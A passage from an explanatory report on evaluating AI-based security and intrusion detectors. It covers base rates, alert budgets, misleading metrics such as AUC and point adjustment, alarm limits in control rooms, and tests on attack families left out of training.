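# Evaluating AI-based security detection systems: novel attacks, alert explanation and operator control

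## What AI detectors do and who acts on their alerts

An AI-based security detector is a program that monitors a stream of data, scores each event or measurement, and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. The data may come from an office network, individual computers, cameras, or the sensors and controllers of a waterworks or power station. For a long time, security detectors used rules that engineers wrote by hand, and many still do. AI-based detectors instead learn to score events and measurements from recorded data, and much of their appeal is that they might catch attacks for which nobody has yet written a rule.

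*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Many incidents are innocent. For example, someone might mistype an address and try to connect to the wrong machine, which can look much like an attempted intrusion in the raw data. Someone therefore has to decide what each alert means, and the organisation that runs the detector (the operator) is responsible for what its people then do.

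### From raw data to action

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a laptop in an accounts department connects to 400 other machines on the company network within a minute. The steps that follow are typical.

For each connection, network equipment records which machine called which, when, how many bytes passed, and on which port (the numbered channel on which a service listens). A laptop keeps its own logs of programs and sign-ins. Many organisations gather all this in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), this brings together log data that would otherwise be scattered across the network, so that a human security team can navigate it.

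Software then turns the records into features, which are numbers that summarise what happened over a period of time. For the laptop, they might be 400 different destinations in sixty seconds, 96% of connection attempts unanswered, and 2 for the hour of the day. The choice of features limits what the detector can pick up. If the designers left out the hour, the same scan would give the model identical input at night and at noon.

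The model is a function *f* that maps the list of features *x* to a score *s* = *f*(*x*), here 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vendor or the operator chooses a threshold *τ*, say 0.90, and the detector raises an alert whenever *s* ≥ *τ*. A score of 0.93 may mean only that this event ranks above one with 0.92, because scores are often not probabilities. It need not mean that 93 out of 100 such events are attacks.

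Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would let the detector catch fainter attacks, but it would also flag more harmless oddities. Raising it to 0.95 would do the reverse. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations prefer to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alerts, although they then spend more time telling the two apart. Adjusting a detector's configuration to improve its accuracy is called tuning.

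An alert usually gives only the laptop's name, the time, a label such as "internal scan" and perhaps the score. The analyst has to look in the system for anything else, such as whether the IT department runs an inventory tool at night, or who signed in to the laptop at 2:08 and from where. If the cause was a monthly inventory run, the analyst closes the alert as false. If a program that nobody recognises started at 2:07, the analyst disconnects the laptop, resets the owner's password and starts checking the machines the laptop reached.

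Some products respond to alerts automatically, before an analyst reviews them. They can end the connection, block the account or address behind it, change the rules of a firewall (the filter that decides which traffic may pass) or remove an infected attachment from an e-mail before delivery. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms specialise in such responses. When a detector triggers them directly, a person reviews the action afterwards or not at all, so whoever set the detector's threshold has in effect decided in advance when to act.

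### Where the score comes from

**Hand-written rules and signatures.** A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, and the detector compares each event with a list of signatures. One of Scarfone and Mell's examples is an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe", which are characteristics of a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against threats on the list, but an attacker who renames the file "freepics2.exe" gets past a signature that looks for the old name. Simple signatures also can't connect events, so they miss attacks made up of several steps that each look unremarkable. Stateful protocol analysis, a related but more elaborate method, checks traffic against a vendor's written model of how a protocol should run and can follow an exchange from one step to the next.

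**Supervised detectors** learn from labelled examples instead of patterns written by hand. Engineers collect recordings of attacks and normal activity, label each record, and let a training procedure adjust the model until its output matches the labels. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual routine for industrial networks. Engineers split the data, for instance into 80% for training and 20% for testing, fit the model on the larger part, and compare its verdicts on the smaller part with the labels. To avoid depending on one split, they may use *k*-fold cross-validation, in which they cut the data into *k* equal parts, train and test *k* times with a different part held back for testing each time, and average the results. The model may be a random forest, which combines many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between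 the classes; or a neural network, which fits a more flexible function.

A supervised detector trained on recordings of scans will probably flag the laptop. It can learn only patterns that appear in its training data, so it may miss attacks that don't resemble them.

An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and flags departures from it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at a network's internet border during working hours, and a much larger share would set off an alert. The laptop's profile of normal activity might be a dozen connections an hour by day and none at night. Four hundred connections in a minute would stand out even if nobody had seen the attacker's tool before.

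The difficulty is learning what normal activity looks like. The training period typically lasts days, sometimes weeks, so a maintenance job that moves large files once a month may fall outside it and cause an alert the first time it runs. If an intruder is already active during training, that activity becomes part of the profile of normal behavior. The profile also becomes outdated as the network changes. Automatic updates avoid this, but an attacker can then start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly enough that it becomes part of the profile.

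Kus and colleagues explain that the method suits industrial networks better than office networks because industrial machines exchange messages in regular patterns, such as a sensor reading at a fixed interval. Physical quantities also depend on one another, so even a small manipulation of the acidity in a water treatment plant can be detectable. Signatures do poorly against that kind of attack because each network packet may be ordinary, with only its timing harmful.

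The label "anomaly detection" can mislead, because some systems sold or published under it have attacks in their training data. Kus and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the finished model whether it has learned normal behaviour, attack signatures or a mixture. A buyer does better to ask what the training data contained than to rely on the label.

**Language models that sort alerts.** Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply, mostly work on alerts that other systems have already raised. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) distinguish upstream systems, which generate alerts from raw data, from downstream ones, which filter, rank, group and explain existing alerts. A downstream language model can summarise an incident, draft a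 response procedure or answer an analyst's questions about the laptop. It depends on the alerts it receives, so if no detector flagged the laptop, it has no alert about the laptop to sort.

Real products mix these methods, and one alert may have passed through several of them before a person sees it.

### The security operations centre and the control room

In a company or public agency, alerts generally go to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the organisation's systems and investigates suspicious activity. In the common division of labour that Ndichu and colleagues describe, tier 1 analysts assess each alert first, tier 2 analysts investigate the ones tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed and reconstruct how attacks unfolded. The alert about the laptop would go first to a tier 1 analyst, and if that analyst closed it, no one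 else may ever look at it.

Camera-based security detectors work the same way, but with video as the raw data. The model scores images for events such as a person climbing a fence, and the alert goes to a guard. The guard can often check the alert by looking at the picture, which an analyst with a table of connection records cannot do.

Staff in a plant control room watch pressures, tank levels and valve positions, and their first duty is to the process. The computers, controllers and sensors that run such processes are called operational technology, or OT. An attack detector in a plant may read network traffic between controllers, sensor values, or both. A sudden drop in pressure could be a valve test, a failing sensor or an attack, and telling them apart takes knowledge of both the plant and intruders. NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), therefore recommends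 that OT security staff help interpret alerts from network monitoring, and warns that behaviour which would suggest an intrusion elsewhere may be normal in a plant.

Acting on a false alert about an office laptop does little harm beyond a morning's lost work for its owner. If the false alert concerns the controller of a chemical dosing pump, disconnecting the controller may leave the control room unable to see or correct the dose, and the safe course may then be to stop the process. Rebooting a machine to see whether that fixes the problem is routine in an office but often impossible in a plant, because many industrial processes run continuously and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. NIST states in its guide that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It lists loss of life, environmental damage and loss of equipment or production among the main risks in operational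 technology (OT), whereas the main risk in ordinary IT is delay to the business.

Ignoring alerts in a plant is still unsafe, because a missed attack can also do physical harm. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, often independent of the normal controls, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit, whatever the cause. A security detector is supposed to detect an intruder earlier, while the readings still look acceptable, but it cannot replace the safety system.

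Some pumping stations and substations have no permanent staff, so an alert has to come early enough for someone to travel there. An incident on the office network can also lead to a plant shutdown if the plant depends on office systems for business applications.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Every event a detector classifies has one of four outcomes. The figures below come from an invented test with 1,000 events, 50 of them attacks.

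| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Correct alert (true positive, TP): 45 | Miss (false negative, FN): 5 |
| **Harmless event** | False alert (false positive, FP): 19 | Correct silence (true negative, TN): 931 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The **detection rate** is the share of attacks that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50, or 90%. Research papers usually call it recall or the true-positive rate.
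- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless events that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 19/950, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP) = 45/64, or about 70%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all events that are attacks: 50/1,000, or 5%.

Precision falls when the base rate of attacks falls, even if the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

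Test reports often summarize these numbers further. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is about 0.79 here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 97.6%, only slightly higher than the 95% that a detector would score on the same events if it never raised an alert.

The term "false-positive rate" can refer to different calculations. In their work on alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues compute it over alerts, as the share of harmless alerts classed as malicious. Others use the term for the share of alerts that are false, which in the example is 19 out of 64, or 30%, compared with 2% by the definition above. Detection rates also depend on the unit of counting. If an attack on a pump lasts ten minutes and the detector scores one sample per second, flagging 60 of the 600 samples gives a detection rate of 10% by samples but 100% by events, because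 staff did get an alert.

### What a vendor's score leaves open

An operator has four questions about a detector: whether it catches new attacks, whether people can check its alerts, whether it is still working, and whether people can take over from it. These questions touch on risks for plants listed in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies. A high score in a vendor's test settles none of these questions, even if the vendor calculated it honestly. Scarfone and Mell warned in 2007 that figures from other parties often came without an explanation of how they were produced, and that testers had no standard method.

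Testers usually draw the training and test data at random from one recording. If the recording contains port scans, both sets contain port scans. The individual test records are new to the model, but the same kinds of attack also appear in its training data. Kus and colleagues therefore argue that precision, recall and F1 obtained this way measure only how well the model detects known attacks, not new ones.

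A tester can use labels to tell whether each alert is right, but the analyst looking at the laptop at a quarter past two has no labels and has to check the alert some other way. Two detectors with identical test scores can differ greatly in how much they help with this, if one lists the 400 destinations and the other gives only the number 0.93. Scarfone and Mell say anomaly detectors are a particular problem, because so many events may lie behind one alert that analysts often struggle to establish why it was raised and whether it is right.

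A detector's test score also becomes outdated as the network gains machines, staff change their habits and attackers change their tools. The operator cannot simply recompute it from daily work. Closed alerts give a fair estimate of precision if the analysts judged them correctly, but the alert log doesn't include missed attacks, so it cannot provide the detection rate on its own. A month with few alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the detector has stopped detecting attacks.

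The last question concerns the organisation more than the model. A benchmark cannot show whether the person on duty has the authority to switch off an automatic block, whether older rules still run in the background, or whether anyone remembers how to monitor the process without the detector. The organisation also needs to know, before installation, whether traffic will keep flowing or stop when a network sensor fails.

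## How a false-alarm rate becomes a daily workload

One event in twenty was an attack in the invented 1,000-event test. Attacks on a working network are far rarer, and that alone can make almost every alert in an analyst's queue false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

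### Why most alerts are false

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of *N* events, the detector raises *N·b·d* true alerts and *N·*(1 − *b*)*·f* false ones. *N* cancels out of the precision:

precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)*·f*)

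Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each day the detector raises 20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts and 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Precision is 19/1,019, or about 1.9%, so analysts close about 53 false alerts for every real one.

Axelsson used the same base rate in the journal version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At that false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% would still have a precision of 58%. Precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on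 the detection rate. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts precision from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold lifts it to 16%.

Solving the formula for *f* gives the false-positive rate that a chosen precision *p* requires:

*f* = *d* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

A precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, one-fiftieth of 0.1%. The analysts would then see 19 false alerts and 19 true ones a day. Even that may be too many false alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

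Such low rates are also hard to verify. In a test with 10,000 harmless events, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.002% would raise 0.2 false alerts on average, so it would usually raise none, as would a detector with a rate several times higher. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alerts in *n* independent harmless events, its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.002% therefore takes about 150,000 harmless events with no false alerts.

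### From staff hours to a threshold

An operator can use the hours its staff have to work out how many alerts they can handle. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. At the same ten minutes each, the 1,019 daily alerts in the example would take about 170 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

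*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (SANS Institute, 2025) describes a baseline security operations centre as having ten full-time staff. At 40 hours a week each, they supply about 57 hours of work a day over a seven-day week. Suppose a third of that time goes to first checks of alerts. At ten minutes per alert, the team can check about 114 alerts a day. If nearly all of them are false, the highest tolerable false-positive rate is about 114 in 999,980 harmless events, or 0.011%. The example detector's rate is roughly nine times that.

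Ten minutes is an average. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) calculate staff time separately for each severity class, multiplying the number of alerts by the share that needs a person and the hours each of those takes. If 80% of alerts take five minutes, 15% take twenty minutes and 5% take an hour, the mean is still ten minutes, but the hour-long alerts take up 30% of the time. A small increase in serious alerts can therefore push staff time over budget even when the total number of alerts looks manageable.

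To turn the budget into a threshold, the operator runs the detector on a recording of, say, fourteen days of its own normal activity and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The budget allows 14 × 114 = 1,596 false alerts over that period, so the threshold goes just above the 1,597th score. If many events share that score, the threshold must exclude all of them. The operator then measures the detection rate at that threshold on separate attack data. This rate will usually be lower than the advertised one because the threshold is stricter.

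A detector that decides at fixed intervals makes a predictable number of decisions each day. At one decision every 30 seconds, it makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) used this arithmetic for a test on plant data. The alarm budget covers all detectors together, and fifty such detectors at 0.1% each would produce 144 false alarms a day.

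Some teams may do better without a fixed threshold. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by risk so that analysts could start at the top and stop when their time ran out. An alert scored higher if its rule had a high severity level, if the same machine had many alerts or many different kinds of alert within a short time, or if the alert was rare or did not recur at regular intervals. Across eight datasets, a random true alert outranked a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranked by severity alone. This approach limits the staff's workload, but on a busy day analysts can still run out of time before they reach a true alert.

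### Weighing a false alert against a miss

A budget tells an operator how many alerts its staff can read, but not how many are worth reading. For that, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a rule based on costs. Let *p* be the probability that an event is an attack. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alert. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Raising the alert is therefore cheaper when

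*p* > cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alert, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a false alert costs $10 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. On the example network, as many as 200,000 events a day could pass that threshold. The rule ignores staff capacity and assigns the thousandth false alert of the day the same cost as the first. An operator with limited staff should use the cost rule's threshold or the budget's, whichever is higher. If the budget's threshold is higher, the gap is an argument for more staff or a better detector.

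The rule also requires probabilities, and raw scores often aren't probabilities. Chowdhury and Tanvir first calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them so that, for example, about a fifth of the events scored 0.2 are attacks. But calibrated scores are accurate only when attacks are as common as they were in the data used for calibration. Suppose a vendor calibrates a detector on a test set in which half the events are attacks, and the detector gives an event a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. On a network where one event in 50,000 is malicious, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.04%.

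### What accuracy, F1 and the ROC curve can hide

The table shows the same detector, with the same detection and false-positive rates, on a balanced test set and on the example network.

| | Test set: 10,000 attacks, 10,000 harmless events | Network: 20 attacks, 999,980 harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9,500 | 19 |
| False alerts | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.04 |
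| Accuracy | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Accuracy rises on the network even though the alerts have become nearly useless. A program that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.998%. F1 drops sharply, but only if the tester computes it at a realistic base rate. F1 also weights precision and detection rate equally, however harmful a missed attack would be, and the threshold that maximises it may produce far more alerts than the staff can read.

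The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. Although the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, it can be an unfair basis for comparing detectors because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose.

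A detector with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate, as two invented detectors show. Detector A ranks half of all attacks above every harmless event and scores the other half at random, so its AUC is 0.75. Detector B ranks every attack above 90% of harmless events but below the remaining 10%, so its AUC is 0.90. A buyer who went by AUC would choose B, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches at least half the attacks and B catches none. To catch any attacks on the example network, B would have to raise about 100,000 false alerts a day.

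A detector with a good AUC can also far exceed the false-positive rate its threshold was set to produce. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors on recordings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. They set each threshold to flag 1% of normal readings in the training data. On later recordings, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings. Two of those four still ranked attacks fairly well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84, but the scores of normal readings had moved past the old threshold.

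When Shi and colleagues let the threshold follow recent scores, the share of normal readings flagged by one of the two detectors fell to 3.3%, while it still caught 71% of attack readings. The other detector still flagged 10% of normal readings. Even a 3.3% rate would mean about 95 false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. An operator therefore needs to know the detection rate at a false-positive rate chosen beforehand, and whether the threshold keeps to that rate on newer data.

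### Flagged samples, noticed attacks and delay

In the earlier example of a ten-minute attack on a pump, the detection rate was 10% by samples and 100% by events. Neither figure gives the time of the first alert. During such an attack, one detector might flag a single sample in the fifth second, and another might flag every sample in the last minute. The second has a much higher detection rate by samples but leaves staff almost no time to act.

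Time to detection, the interval from the start of an attack to the first alert during it, captures this difference. Testers should report missed attacks alongside it, because an average over detected attacks alone can improve when a detector stops catching the slow, difficult ones. Some detectors wait for several suspicious readings in a row before they raise an alert, which reduces false alarms but adds delay. If a detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, requiring three suspicious readings in a row adds at least a minute. The operator can compare the total delay with the time the process takes to reach a dangerous state.

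Some published scores for time-series detectors depend on point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one sample during an attack, the tester counts every sample of that attack as detected, and then calculates precision, detection rate and F1. The reasoning is that a single alert is enough to warn someone. But one chance hit in a long attack then counts as hundreds of detected samples, while a false alarm still counts as only one sample. According to Shi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that the procedure can inflate reported performance and distort comparisons between detectors.

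A program that ignores its input and flags 0.5% of samples at random shows the flaw. Suppose a recording has 120,000 samples and contains 20 attacks of 600 samples each. The program has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one sample in any given attack, because 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. It will therefore hit about 19 of the 20 attacks and raise about 540 false alarms. Its F1 is about 0.01 without adjustment and about 0.95 with it.

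Shi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wu and Keogh on flaws in widely used time-series benchmarks, and a 2025 benchmark, TAB, that examines inconsistencies in how researchers evaluate detectors. They score each timestamp separately instead of using point adjustment, and also report results by attack. But long attacks dominate timestamp-level scores. One detector on SWaT had an AUC of 0.43 with all attacks included and 0.54 without the longest. A useful report would therefore give the share of attacks detected, the detection delays, and the number of separate false alarms per day.

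### Alert loads in security operations centres

The best-known figure for false alerts comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study that surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% is one interviewee's estimate, and survey answers varied widely. One participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

Much of the 99% consisted of what the interviewees called benign triggers, alerts in which a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. A vendor could fairly say that the rule worked as written, but an analyst still had to check each alert, so benign triggers count as false alerts in an alert budget.

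Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, or roughly 2,700 to 14,900 per member, although from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from failed attempts. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre deliberately keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so its numbers may not apply to a company behind a firewall.

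Newer measurements are narrower in scope. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool in one company, or about 2,150 a day, including those from a simulated attack. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an attack investigation system, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation after filtering and removal of duplicates. These figures count different things at different stages, so an average of them would mean little, and an operator has to count its own alerts.

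Surveys have found that many teams can't keep up with their alerts, though vendors paid for some of the evidence. Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025) found that false positives remained the leading operational burden. According to the SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored paper, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a similar result from a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by a company that sells AI for security operations.

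### Alert fatigue

Overload also affects the alerts that analysts do read. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as the point at which at least one of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false-positive rate, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. An operator can estimate the fall in accuracy by inserting known test alerts at different hours and comparing the verdicts. If a detector flags 95% of attacks but tired analysts recognise only half of those alerts as real, the organisation catches 47.5% of attacks.

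Alahmadi and colleagues describe such a failure at the US retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed detection tool found the attackers' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that security centres often avoid automatic responses because false positives have eroded their trust.

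Some responses to alert overload create lasting gaps in detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes sorting alerts after a rule has produced them from narrowing the rule itself. Sorting keeps the original alert available for review. But if a team excludes a noisy program from a rule, the rule will also miss an attacker who later uses that program, until somebody removes the exclusion.

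### Alarm limits in control rooms

Process industries have long had their own limits on alarm rates, mainly from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, as acceptable for one console operator in normal operation. ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable rate at about twice that and classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

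These limits cover every alarm at the console, including those for pressure, temperature and failed equipment. A security detector that raises three false alarms a day would use about 2% of the daily limit of 144, and one that raises 29 would use 20%. The fifty detectors in the earlier example would use the whole limit. False alarms also tend to come in bursts, such as when maintenance disturbs several sensors at once, so an acceptable daily total can still include a flood.

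ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the console operator. A security alert that first requires a search of network records doesn't meet that definition and should go to OT security staff. An alert that calls for an immediate change to the process, such as switching a pump to manual control, belongs in the control room and is subject to the same limits as every other alarm there.

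## Testing network detectors on attacks left out of training

An alert budget caps the number of false alerts, but an operator still doesn't know from it which attacks the detector will catch within that cap. Published scores for familiar attacks are often close to perfect. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, traces doubts about performance on unfamiliar attacks to *Outside the Closed World* (2010), where Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic. In a closed world, the training data contains every kind of traffic the model will meet, which is not true of real networks. Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, still describe near-perfect performance as an illusion that loses its value once unseen attacks arrive.

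### Four meanings of "novel"

The words "novel", "unknown" and "zero-day" can refer to at least four situations, and a detector may work in one and fail in another. The laptop that contacted 400 machines at 2:10 a.m. can illustrate all of them.

An attacker might break into a laptop through a flaw that the software's developer doesn't know about, and then scan the network as any other intruder would. This is a zero-day attack in the strict sense, because the developer has had zero days to fix the flaw. Although the break-in method is new, a detector that has learned to recognise scans can still catch the attacker scanning the network.

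An attacker might instead vary a known attack, for example by contacting one machine every ten seconds rather than 400 a minute. The method stays the same and only the feature values change.

A new attack family works in a way that doesn't appear in the training data. For example, a detector trained only on scans, traffic floods and password guessing has had no examples of a program that stays mostly idle on a laptop and sends its controller a few hundred bytes twice a day.

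Finally, a detector may face a familiar attack on an unfamiliar network. Suppose the vendor trained the detector at a company where no machine ever contacts more than thirty others, but the buyer's IT department runs inventory tools every night. The detector's training included this kind of scanning attack, but what it learned about normal traffic doesn't apply to the buyer's network.

### What documented zero-day attacks had in common

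Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, compiled 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities from a list kept by Google's Project Zero, a public database that goes back to 2006, and 42 incidents they gathered themselves. About 71% of the vulnerabilities were memory-corruption flaws, which let an attacker alter a program's memory in ways its developers did not intend. They conclude that the vulnerabilities were new, but not what the attackers did with them.

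Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used component that writes logs for other software. An attacker could send text that made the component fetch code from elsewhere and run it. Attackers have long tried to run code on other people's machines, and only this way of doing it was new. The flaw had existed for more than eight years before it was disclosed.

From this they argue that many researchers who claim to detect zero-day attacks have built anomaly detectors and overstate what these can do. Their objection to the zero-day label is fair, because a detector that flags unusual traffic can't be relied on to catch attacks on unknown flaws, which may look statistically normal.

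The 937 records are weaker evidence than they appear, though. The two larger sources list only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every record involves an unknown vulnerability, and an attack that used a new technique against a known flaw could not appear. Neither source contains any of the hardware flaws that make up almost 17% of the 42 incidents, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of list. Jibunoh and colleagues also did not test any detectors. They infer from quick patches that many supposed zero-day detections came after disclosure, but a patch date doesn't record who detected what. One of their figures is wrong, since 63 of 344 vulnerabilities is 18%, not 47.7%.

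If most intruders behave in familiar ways once they are inside, a detector trained on that behaviour has a chance of catching them whichever flaw they used to get in. A vendor that promises "zero-day detection" should therefore say whether its product flags the break-in or the activity that follows.

### What each test design can prove

| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good score shows | What remains open |
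|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of one recording | Individual records | It recognises attacks like those in its training data | New families, later traffic, other networks |
| Split by time | Later traffic, sometimes new families | It still works on traffic recorded later | Which of the two changes caused a poor score |
| Leave-one-family-out | One whole attack family | It flags that family without any example of it | Other families, other networks |
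| Training on one network, testing on another | Normal traffic, equipment and often the attacks | It works on that second network without retraining | Which difference caused a poor score |
| Live exercise | Whatever the hired attackers choose to do | Detector and staff catch those attacks under working conditions | Attacks that nobody tried |

A split by time needs particular care, because two ways of making it can give very different results on the same data. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint, compared them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a ten-day recording of a test network on which different attacks ran on different days. The first method put the earliest 60% of each kind of traffic into training and the rest into the test. Three models scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each kind of traffic) of about 0.8, the same as with a random split. The second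 method divided the whole recording with a single cut at 60%, and the score fell to about 0.02. Seven attack families occurred only after the cut, and the models recognised none of them.

The score of 0.02 may overstate the failure. The models had to name the exact kind of attack, which is impossible for a kind they had never seen. If a model had mistaken an unseen flood for a different attack, an analyst would still have received a useful alert, but the score would have been zero. The comparison still shows that a vendor who reports a "time-based test" has to say whether the later period contained attack families missing from the earlier one.

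In a live exercise, a hired team attacks the operator's own network while the detector and the staff work as usual. No other design tests every step from raw data to a person's decision. But a team can stage only a few attacks, so the exercise estimates the detection rate poorly. Even if the detector catches all five attacks in an exercise, its true rate for attacks of that kind could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

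### How to run a leave-one-family-out test

The leave-one-family-out test changes only one thing, the presence of an attack family in training, so a drop in detection has a clear cause. The procedure is as follows:

1. Remove exact duplicates, records with conflicting labels, and fields that identify particular machines or times.
2. Group the attacks into families. Close relatives belong in the same family, since otherwise the test becomes too easy.
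3. Set aside two portions of normal traffic, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring false alerts.
4. Take one family out of the training data completely, including any data used to scale the features or choose the model's settings.
5. Train a new model on normal traffic and the remaining families.
6. Set the threshold on the first portion of normal traffic, at the false-positive rate that the alert budget allows.
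7. Run the model on the missing family and record the share that it flags. Measure the false-positive rate on the second portion of normal traffic.
8. Put the family back, take out the next one, and start again from step 4. Then repeat everything with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling and training.

If *d*ₖ is the detection rate for family *k* when the model has trained without it, the average over *K* families is

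mean held-out detection = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_K) / *K*

This average gives a family with 32 test records the same weight as one with 5,000, so the report should also list the rate for each family.

An anomaly detector needs no retraining between attack families. A supervised detector has to be retrained for each family left out, so only the organisation that trains it can run the test, and a buyer has to ask for the results. Cost is not a good reason for lacking them, because Zaro ran the main experiment described below, with every model and all five seeds, in 76 minutes on a rented graphics processor.

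### Zaro's results

Zaro used a version of CIC-IDS2017 that other researchers had corrected. The dataset is a five-day recording of network traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Each record is a flow, a summary of one exchange between two machines. After cleaning, the data held 1.7 million flows and six attack families large enough to test.

Two of the four supervised detectors were a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The other two were neural networks: a 1D-CNN, which detects local patterns in the list of features, and an FT-Transformer, which learns how features relate to one another. Zaro set every threshold to flag 1% of normal flows and averaged the results over five seeds.

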